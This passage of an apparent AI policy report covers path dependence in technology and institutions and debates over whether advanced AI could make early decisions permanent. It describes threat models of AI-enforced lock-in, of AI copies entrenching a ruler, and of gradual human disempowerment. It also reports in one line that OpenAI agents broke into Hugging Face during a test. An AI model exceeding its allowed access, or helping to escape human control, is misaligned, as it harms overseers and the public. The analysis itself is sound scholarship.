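The most serious objection is that consultation may give people no power. The European Commission says its panel's recommendations will "inform" its work, and OpenAI decided for itself which of the public's preferences to adopt. A developer could bind itself a little by promising in advance to adopt any proposal that 80 per cent of every group supports, unless it publishes its reasons for refusing within 60 days. It could still refuse a popular proposal that it considered dangerous. Kasy would probably consider this far too weak, because the company would keep the data, the computing power and the final decision.

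## What economics and history say about the lasting effect of early choices

A developer's decisions about how its model behaves this year may also affect how later models behave, because customers, programmers and rivals build on what already exists. This would be an example of path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. If path dependence is strong, decisions about frontier AI deserve much more care now than similar decisions will in ten years, but if it is weak, people can correct most mistakes later.

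### How a small lead grows

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. In the early 1870s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters on his typewriter so that the metal bars carrying them would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with his QWERTY layout. Rivals soon sold machines without these bars, some with a more sensible keyboard. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

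David thinks QWERTY lasted because touch typing was developed on QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought machines that typists could use, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

He compares this process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose technologies A and B have one adopter each, and every newcomer picks A with a probability equal to its current share. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If she picks A, the second picks A with a probability of two thirds, and so on. When there are $N$ adopters and A's share is $x$, its expected final share is also $x$, and the standard deviation of the final share is

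$$\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{N+1}}.$$

| Newcomers so far | Of whom chose A | Expected final share of A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 7 | 8/12 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 70 | 71/102 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 701/1002 | 0.014 |

After $n$ newcomers, on average only $2/(n+2)$ of the original variance remains. The first ten therefore account for five sixths of it and the first hundred for 98 per cent, even if ten million more follow. Newcomers choose without regard to quality, so A can stay ahead even if B is better.

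In this simple urn model, both technologies keep a share of the market. In the version David applies to keyboards, popularity attracts newcomers more strongly, and one technology eventually takes the whole market. If the chance of choosing each technology were proportional to the square of its number of adopters, a lead of 8 to 4 would give A an 80 per cent chance of attracting the next newcomer, instead of 67 per cent.

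*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models people choosing between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half the newcomers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Suppose each newcomer values her favourite at 10 and the other at 6, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of that technology. Once one technology is five adopters ahead, every later newcomer chooses it, including those who naturally prefer the other. Reaching that lead takes 25 newcomers on average. If each earlier adopter added only 0.1, the lead would have to be 41, which would take 1,681 newcomers on average.

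Rescuing the losing technology becomes more expensive with delay. When A is five ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to make B's natural customers choose B. A hundred adopters later, it must exceed 101. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset, as in the climate model described earlier. He adds that governments may not know which technology deserves support, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

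The theory has influenced companies too. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas. An AI developer that sells access cheaply so that programmers build on its model may be making the same bet.

### What weakens an early lead

In the urn model, nobody chooses on merit, but a minority who did would eventually change the result. Suppose one newcomer in five ignores what others have chosen, and four fifths of these people pick B. A's share then drifts towards 20 per cent, whatever happened at the start. The drift is slow. If A begins with 8 of 12 adopters, its expected share is still 39 per cent when there are 1,200 adopters and 27 per cent when there are 120,000. An early lead can last for much of an industry's life without being permanent.

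People can also switch away from an early choice. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when connecting railways use it too, which can keep a bad gauge in use. But in 1886, railways in the American South agreed on a date and converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. There were few enough railways to reach an agreement, which isn't true of typists choosing a keyboard layout.

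Early events matter little when returns diminish. For example, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

Competition can overturn a lead even where compatibility matters. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975, more than two years before recorders using the rival VHS format reached American shops. Liebowitz and Margolis report in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one by mid-1979. VHS's larger cassettes held longer recordings, and the first American model could record for four hours.

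### When a lasting choice is a mistake

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a country that drives on the left would find it hard to switch, but it would be no better off driving on the right. In the second, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have known at the time that another was better. In the third, people failed to take a better option that was worth its cost, even though somebody knew or could have found out about it.

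Only third-degree path dependence implies an avoidable mistake. In the second degree, even a wiser government with the same information would have made the same choice, so the bad result doesn't show that the government should have been in charge.

They also doubt that avoidable mistakes last, because someone could usually profit from correcting them. They discuss one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A or 4 from B, but B becomes better once more than 30 people have adopted it. Suppose the payoff rises by 0.1 with each earlier adopter of A and by 0.3 with each earlier adopter of B. Without intervention, everybody chooses A, and a hundred adopters get 1,495 in total, compared with the 1,885 they would get from B. A company that owned B could pay the first 20 people to choose it, for a total of about 63, and later adopters would then choose B without being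 paid. The company would make a profit if it could recover a sixth of the extra 390 from its customers.

This argument is persuasive for video recorders, whose buyers got most of the benefit and could pay for it. It is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A company that chooses a safer AI design can't charge people who are not yet born, however much they would benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis also risk defining mistakes away, because they don't count a failure to coordinate as a mistake if coordinating would have cost too much. That is a sensible test of a proposed policy, but people can still be stuck with a bad result that the test doesn't count as a mistake.

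### The dispute over the keyboard

David's case that QWERTY was the wrong standard relied partly on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s. The Navy reportedly found that typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout earned back the cost within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) retells the search for the Navy report. In the report, 14 typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75 per cent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the report measured the two groups' speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself. If the results had been right, retraining typists on Dvorak would have returned at least 2,200 per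 cent a year, and it is hard to believe that every large employer would have turned that down.

A government test in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who continued on QWERTY. The test included only 20 people, and it is better evidence about retraining experienced typists than about what a beginner should learn.

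Even if the Dvorak keyboard is faster than QWERTY, the gain might not justify switching. In a 1973 study, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. Someone who types for two hours each working day would save about three minutes a day and need more than eight years to recover the time spent training.

More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, reported evidence strongly supporting David and Arthur. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was close to the best solution to the jamming problem. In a book by Mark Twain, letters on neighbouring type bars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. The need to prevent jams explains why Sholes chose QWERTY much better than it explains why people still use it on keyboards that can't jam.

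Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But a laboratory session can't reproduce years of learned habits. Overall, the evidence supports David's claim that early events can decide a standard, but it doesn't show that the keyboard was a costly mistake.

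### Effects that lasted for centuries

Institutions may last longer than products. David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) suggests that shared experience teaches people what to expect of each other, which lets them coordinate without anyone in charge. Changing the rules then means changing many people's expectations at once. Organisations also depend on channels and codes of communication, which are durable much as buildings or machines are.

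Economists have looked for lasting effects of early choices by comparing places with different histories. One of the most careful studies is Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities made communities inside a fixed boundary send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Communities just outside the boundary were exempt.

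Dell compared districts just inside and just outside the boundary, along a stretch where the land and the population had been similar. Climate and soil change gradually with distance, so a sudden change in living standards at the boundary suggests that forced labour or its consequences caused it. Around 2000, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

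Her explanation is that the authorities had limited large estates inside the boundary, because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners had secure property rights and enough influence to get roads built, and those roads still help farmers reach markets. An official in 1573 could hardly have predicted this. A decision may have effects for centuries that the people who made it could not usefully control.

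Other researchers report even longer effects. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns where people murdered Jews during the Black Death were more likely to see antisemitic violence in the 1920s. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits the idea that newcomers with other habits wear down an early lead. (AI systems that enforced an institution's rules might not wear down in this way.)

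The Irish economist Morgan Kelly thinks many such results could be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred districts don't provide a hundred independent observations. If they form ten clusters of ten nearly identical districts, the study really has about ten observations, and its true margin of error is about 3.2 times the one reported. A result that seemed to have less than a 1 in 10,000 probability of arising by chance would then have a probability of about 1 in 5.

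In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with random numbers that were similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, these numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history had. In a paper a year later, he checked 25 studies for broad geographical trends, such as a gradual change from north to south. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the best-known ones were no longer statistically significant.

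This is a good reason not to treat a long list of published studies as proof that early events usually persist, though it doesn't show that history has no lasting effects. Chance is a less likely explanation when there is separate evidence for a plausible mechanism, as with Dell's roads. Researchers also have more reason to write about an effect that lasted 400 years than about one that vanished after 20. Donald Davis and David Weinstein did study an effect that faded, and found that most Japanese cities destroyed by bombing in the Second World War regained their relative size within about 15 years.

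### Three deliberate decisions about technology

Most of these cases involve accidents or decisions made for other reasons. Scientists and governments have sometimes tried to steer a new technology deliberately, and the effect of each attempt depends on what would have happened without it.

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine DNA from different organisms, because they might create new diseases. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed the rules within a few years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

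Without the pause, the experiments would probably have started some months earlier and, judging by what biologists know now, caused no disaster. Genetic engineering would look much the same today. The pause was still reasonable, because nobody knew in 1974 how the experiments would turn out. The Asilomar meeting may have had more effect on who made the rules than on the science. Several members of Congress proposed laws in 1977 to regulate the research, and none passed. One might have passed if scientists had not already accepted limits, though the publicity around Asilomar also helped cause the alarm behind the bills.

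Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a child, and there is no credible report of anyone doing it. The bans are probably only part of the reason, since the United States has no federal law against it and no known case either. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs, and nobody cloned a monkey by the same method until 2017. Few doctors would have taken such a risk with a child, and most infertile couples had better options.

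If no country had banned human cloning, a few cloned children might exist by now, but a large industry seems unlikely. The bans could matter more if cloning becomes safe, because no companies or parents yet depend on it enough to lobby to keep it legal. The case is weak evidence that governments can hold back a technology that millions of customers already want, such as AI.

**Nuclear reactors.** More than four fifths of today's power reactors use ordinary water for cooling. The US Navy chose this type for its submarines, which needed a compact reactor, and American companies then adapted it for power stations with government support. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this early lead had decided the market, although other designs might have turned out better. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model of his in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty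 about it. Private buyers may therefore settle too early on whichever design has a head start, while a planner who valued what everyone learned from experiments would run more of them.

Without the submarines, gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would probably have a larger share of nuclear power. Canada and Britain developed such reactors partly because these designs could run on natural uranium. America's weapons programme had already given it plants for enriching uranium, so it might have chosen ordinary water anyway. It is much less clear that nuclear power would have been cheaper or safer. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were late and expensive, but they never had the decades of worldwide experience that improved their rivals.

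Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nobody can prove or refute a claim about how good a neglected technology would have become. For AI, this strengthens Gans's case for funding research on several designs early.

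## Whether advanced AI would make early decisions permanent

The forced labour that Spain imposed in Peru still affected living standards almost two centuries after it ended. But civilisation could last for millions of years, and some researchers think advanced AI would let people fix parts of society in place for that long. When they call decisions about AI uniquely important for this reason, they rely on several claims that need different evidence:

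- **Early decisions matter for decades.** The standards, laws and companies of the 2020s will still affect life in the 2060s.
- **Early decisions matter for as long as civilisation lasts.** Nothing that happens later will undo their effects.
- **People can predict the effects.** Someone today can tell which choice will turn out better in the long run.
- **A particular laboratory or government can change the outcome.** The same thing wouldn't have happened anyway.

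History supports the claim about decades in at least some cases, but the claim about the whole of civilisation depends on arguments about technology that nobody has built yet.

The importance of a laboratory's decision depends on the laboratory's influence and judgement, as well as on whether the result is permanent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some rule for AI systems becomes permanent this century, and a 1 per cent chance that one laboratory's decision settles which of two rules it is. Suppose also that by studying the question, the laboratory picks the better rule 60 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Studying the question then raises the chance of a good permanent rule by 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.1, or three in ten thousand. For someone who gives future people full weight, that could be worth a great deal. But if the laboratory can't do better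 than a coin toss, its work has no expected long-run value, however long the rule lasts.

### How an institution could outlast its founders

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue in detail that such permanence is technically possible. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has four steps:

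1. **Store the founders' values.** A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about what it means. An AI system that understood the founders' intentions could judge new cases directly, and error correction could keep digital copies of it intact. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of every digit and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one in a million chance of corruption between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion.
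2. **Build AI systems that pursue those values.** Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that developers could manage it with enough time, because they can test AI systems in many simulated situations and may learn to read their reasoning. If developers fail but keep building more capable systems, the alternative may be rule by AI systems with other goals.
3. **Stop the systems from drifting.** An AI system that learns may also change its goals. For an important decision, the institution could restart a fresh copy of the original system, or take a vote among several. If each of five systems has a 1 per cent chance of having drifted at random, a majority will have drifted only about once in 100,000 cases. Voting doesn't help when the same experience changes them all in the same way. A very cautious institution could avoid such experiences by halting philosophy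 or even technological progress.
4. **Protect the institution.** Copies on several continents would survive any local disaster. An institution that also dominated the world's economy and armed forces could watch for anyone building a rival and stop them.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and protection solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to accept complete stagnation could probably achieve it. They put the probability that stability for trillions of years is feasible at 20 per cent or more.

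"AGI and Lock-in" deals mainly with whether lock-in is feasible, and much less with how likely it is. One of its conditions is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution that would maintain it. That would take far more agreement than governments reached in 2026, when they settled on little more than a hotline for AI incidents and a promise of more talks.

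### How a short period of control could extend itself

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. For example, AI systems could enforce a country's constitution, or enforce a treaty between countries on both sides.

Advanced AI could also make early decisions permanent by making a ruler immortal. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained a close imitation of it, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. The copies are more worrying than long life alone, because they would replace the people who might overthrow him. Long life alone would probably matter less. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator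 would stay in power only four years longer.

Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator wouldn't need secret police to control subjects designed to support him. MacAskill worries about democracies too. Moral views may improve partly because younger people replace older ones, and a society that designed its successors to agree with it could lose that source of improvement. People might also edit their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

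Other changes would remove the disturbances that have overturned past regimes. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would no longer upset the existing order. A world government or a single dominant country would have no foreign rivals to fear. If rivals remained but defence became far easier than attack, each could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks this might apply to star systems, so whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely.

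A group could gain permanent control without having it at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government that can stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in the first 10 years, and that this chance halves in each later period even as the periods double in length. It then has about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance instead stays at 5 per cent in every period, the government will almost certainly fall eventually, but it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

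MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to go well or badly, an event that shifted the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, would remove a third of the variance. In the urn model of competing technologies, the first newcomer's choice also removes a third. MacAskill's estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation. It leaves most of the variance for later centuries, so it is much weaker than a claim that this century decides everything.

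### The yearly chance of reversal

Much of the dispute about permanence is over how likely an arrangement is to be reversed in any given year, which nobody can measure. If that chance is a constant $r$, the arrangement lasts $1/r$ years on average, and its chance of lasting $t$ years is $(1-r)^t$.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Average life | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
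|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Watching whether an arrangement lasts can't distinguish these cases soon enough to be useful. Even with a 1 per cent yearly chance of reversal, an arrangement has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first decade, so ten years without a reversal provide very little evidence that the rate is lower. Researchers have to estimate the very low rates from arguments about what could cause a reversal.

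Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology and internal rebellion as past causes of instability. Suppose an arrangement has a 1 per cent yearly risk of being reversed, with foreign powers contributing 0.3 percentage points, deaths of leaders 0.3, new technology 0.2 and rebellion 0.2. If AI eliminated every cause except foreign powers, the arrangement would last 333 years on average and have a 5 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. Control for millions of years requires eliminating almost every cause of reversal, which is why global dominance, or a world in which attacks hardly ever succeed, is so important to the argument.

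### If effects wash out

The usual objection to the idea that early decisions could become permanent is that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods, and many historical examples support it. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except one and had other gods' names erased, but after his death people gradually returned to the old religion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan's cities also recovered from being bombed.

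The objection can be made without knowing what would end an AI-enforced constitution. An overlooked fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year would almost certainly do so within a million years, as the table shows. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They also accept that people who start with different values might reach similar conclusions after enough reflection, in which case who was in charge at the start would matter much less.

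MacAskill replies that past change is poor evidence of future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 99 per cent within 5,000 years but less than 10 per cent within the next hundred. So this argument is much stronger support for the claim that something will eventually become permanent than for the claim that this will happen soon.

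Many people who think the effects of present actions fade over time make an exception for extinction. MacAskill disputes this. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50 per cent chance of settling our part of the universe. If both chances were 50 per cent, the region would have only a 25 per cent chance of staying empty after human extinction. These probabilities are guesses, but the logic is sound. Anyone who says that preventing extinction has lasting value is predicting how good the distant future will be, because they have to believe that human civilisation would be at least somewhat better than nothing and not much worse than its possible replacements.

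A person who finds the objection convincing can still be uncertain about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the reversal rate is 1 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.001 per cent. She should then give an arrangement about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it from the lower rate, which she considers unlikely. The objection is stronger against the claim that the long-term effects of early decisions can be predicted. Officials in 2026 may be no better at judging which AI rules will look wise in the year 3000 than Spanish officials were at foreseeing the effects of forced labour in Peru.

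If the effects of early decisions fade over time, a government should judge its AI policy by the results over the coming decades and by the chance of extinction. It would still face most of the decisions covered so far, including how long to delay a dangerous model and how to protect people who lose their jobs.

### If technology follows incentives whatever anyone chooses

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, accept that AI will transform the world but deny that anyone can choose how. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if barriers delay it.

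Their best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar forms of irrigation, writing and tax-collecting bureaucracy.

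Barnett and colleagues explain the apparent exceptions by asking whether a technology has substitutes. A country can give up nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but no conventional weapon can replace a nuclear one, and many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. They argue that human cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, whereas AI that does whole jobs would bring a large one immediately. A cleaner with better tools can still clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation is inevitable and that people should hasten it, because they also expect it to bring cures and great wealth.

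In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies by pointing to inventions that people had but didn't use. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long paved roads, but had no carts. He also says that governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. His most serious complaint is that nothing could refute the theory, because whenever people decline to develop a technology, the theory's defenders can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage.

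Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Barnett and colleagues end their essay with a job advertisement for software engineers. Drago recommends AI systems aligned to individual users as an alternative to full automation, and he co-founded a company that builds them.

Simultaneous invention is evidence that a technology would have arrived without a particular inventor, but not that the same people would have controlled it. Without Bell, Gray would probably have produced a telephone very soon, but the order in which their lawyers filed helped decide who received the patent and so controlled the business. Incentives may likewise decide what AI can eventually do without deciding who owns it or which laws govern it. Nuclear weapons also fit the theory less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest, since only nine states have them today and many more could have built them.

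Their advice to hurry doesn't follow from inevitability. Even if policy can change only the date, the best date depends on whether safety researchers would use the extra time well, as in the models of growth and extinction risk. The distribution of income would also become urgent. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects governments to share the wealth, as they already do on a large scale. Drago answers that states that live on oil revenue, and so don't depend on their citizens' work, have often neglected those citizens.

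He therefore wants developers to build tools for workers now, while workers still have wages to spend on them. Once enough people lose their jobs, the market for such tools could disappear even if the tools would have worked. This is a better argument for early action than any in his history of the wheel, because the loss of that market would become harder to reverse with time.

### If adoption is slow and people can correct mistakes

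In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that AI will change society quickly enough to take such choices away. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species with a will of its own. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, early adoption of those products, and the adaptation of people and organisations to them. Each stage takes time, and a model that does well in tests may still not make a useful product.

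*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through the economy slowly, and AI's small effects so far on national output and software releases largely support this. If adoption stays slow, governments can observe most harms in a few places before those harms spread. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical blog post, grants that the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035.

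Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise preparing for surprises and learning quickly. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that nobody can foresee AI's effects, so institutions have to be able to adapt. They expect that drastic interventions meant to control superintelligent AI would make things worse.

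But slow adoption across the economy doesn't rule out fast adoption where power is concentrated. Hospitals and law firms could take 30 years to reorganise around AI while one army or intelligence service did so in three. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had the chance to adopt them. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to a critic who makes a similar distinction. The critic accepts that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but thinks that cyberattacks and biological weapons justify limits on what companies may release. The essay instead proposes more investment in resilience, and concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

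The two camps contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Someone could agree with them about the median and still put the chance of a lasting dictatorship at 5 per cent, which would be enough to justify some precautions.

### If control slips away in small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, agree that change could be gradual but do not find this reassuring. They start with why economies and governments serve people's needs at all. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers and soldiers. People therefore have influence even when nobody intends to give them any.

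People could lose their influence over decisions even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to faster rivals. Students stop training for work that they expect AI to do, which gives employers even more reason to automate it. If firms handed a twentieth of their remaining decisions to AI each year, no single year would look like a turning point, but after 45 years people would be making only a tenth of the decisions they make now.

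People might not feel poorer as labour's share of output fell. If it fell from 60 to 6 per cent while output grew twentyfold, total wages would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

Voters may struggle to use the state to protect themselves, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens. If it also pays most of their income, it gains power over them. This is a real problem for the negative income tax recommended earlier, which protects people's living standards but makes them dependent on whoever controls the budget. Companies that profit from automation could also spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, so people who lose influence over the economy, the state or culture could lose influence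 over the other two as well.

The August 2026 paper *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is questionable because workers who are losing their income may strike or vote for a ban while companies and states still need their cooperation, and companies could lose the political support they need to build data centres. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would.

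If "Gradual Disempowerment" is right, aligning each AI system with its owner's instructions won't be enough, because the owners may be competing in ways that harm everyone. The paper recommends measuring the share of important decisions that AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. It regards limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them, and countries that impose limits may fall behind those that don't. It concludes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans' gradual loss of influence.

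### Measures that suit several of these views

A government can't wait to find out which view is right, and much of the advice conflicts.

| If this is right | What a government should do | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A few people could entrench themselves for ever | Prevent anyone from gaining lasting control | Making today's values unchangeable |
| Effects wash out | Judge policy by the next few decades and the risk of extinction | Planning for the distant future |
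| Technology follows incentives | Arrange how to share the gains | Trying to ban full automation |
| Adoption is slow and correctable | Gather evidence and build resilience | Drastic restrictions on development |
| Control slips away in small steps | Measure people's influence and coordinate with other countries | Relying only on well-behaved AI models |

Expiry dates do reasonably well under most views of how advanced AI will develop. A law that lapses every ten years unless the legislature renews it, with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time, has an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century. A law with no expiry date and a 0.5 per cent chance of repeal each year has a 61 per cent chance. For people who expect slow adoption, renewal debates are a chance to use new evidence. For those who fear a gradual loss of control, an expiry date on an AI system's authority forces officials to notice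 how much they have handed over, although competitors may still push them to renew it.

An expiry date also ends good protections as easily as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might usefully resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A government could apply this by putting expiry dates on powers but not on the rights that limit them. For example, permission for an AI system to direct the police could lapse after two years, while the duty to hold elections would have no expiry date. The people who hold a power must not control its renewal, or they could extend it, as MacAskill's imaginary world government does.

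Limits on concentrated power are also useful under several views. A legislature could forbid any one official or company from commanding most of the military's AI systems, and require several independent bodies to approve changes to them. This protects against a coup, and a century of dictatorship is worth preventing even if its effects later fade. Limiting concentrated power also matters if full automation is inevitable, because people without wages will depend on whoever owns the machines. Drago proposes spreading power further through freely available models and widely distributed computing power. But publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a government might do better to spread ownership of AI companies and buy from several of them.

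Another approach is to spend money now to keep options open, which helps under many different futures. In his newsletter, *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a paper by the American research organisation RAND that recommends this for the United States, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. The reasoning about option value is sound, but the paper's aim is a geopolitical advantage for one country. If the United States preserves the option to become dominant, using it could eliminate everyone else's options.

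The hardest conflict is between the dangers of concentrated power and those of competition. Dividing power among many companies and states makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, but it strengthens the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues blame for the loss of human control. An authority strong enough to stop every country from giving in to that pressure might also be strong enough to make its own power permanent. A treaty with a narrow purpose and a fixed term would carry less of this risk. Agreements between rivals are fragile because either side may cheat. AI systems would ease that problem if they could one day enforce treaties reliably, and MacAskill notes that AI-enforced treaties needn't last for ever. For instance, two countries could agree to limit automated weapons for 20 years and require the enforcing systems to shut down at the end unless both legislatures voted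 to continue.

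## How advice reaches decisions and what distorts it

A government that wants to limit what AI companies can do needs advisers who understand the companies and are free to criticise them. Such advisers are getting harder to find, because the companies hold the most useful data and have been hiring the economists who know how to use it.

### Who asks, who knows and who has to listen

Advice can come from at least six places. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts and laws differ.

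| Source of advice | Who sets the question | Who holds the data | Who may publish | Who must answer the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff inside a laboratory | The team and its managers | The company | The company decides | Nobody outside the company |
| Outside advisers working with a company | Both sides, by negotiation | The company | The advisers, within agreed limits | Nobody |
| Independent evaluators | Both sides, by negotiation | The company, which shows them part of it | The evaluators, within agreed limits | The company, if it has promised to |
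| Universities | The researcher | Mostly public sources | The researcher | Nobody |
| Central banks | The bank | The bank and statistical offices | The bank | The bank's own policymakers, informally |
| Government institutes | Ministers or the institute | Official surveys and records | The institute, if the law protects it | Ministers, if the law requires it |

Staff at AI labs know the most and are closest to the decisions, but their employers control what they publish. Professors can publish anything, but they rely mostly on public information, and companies don't have to respond to them.

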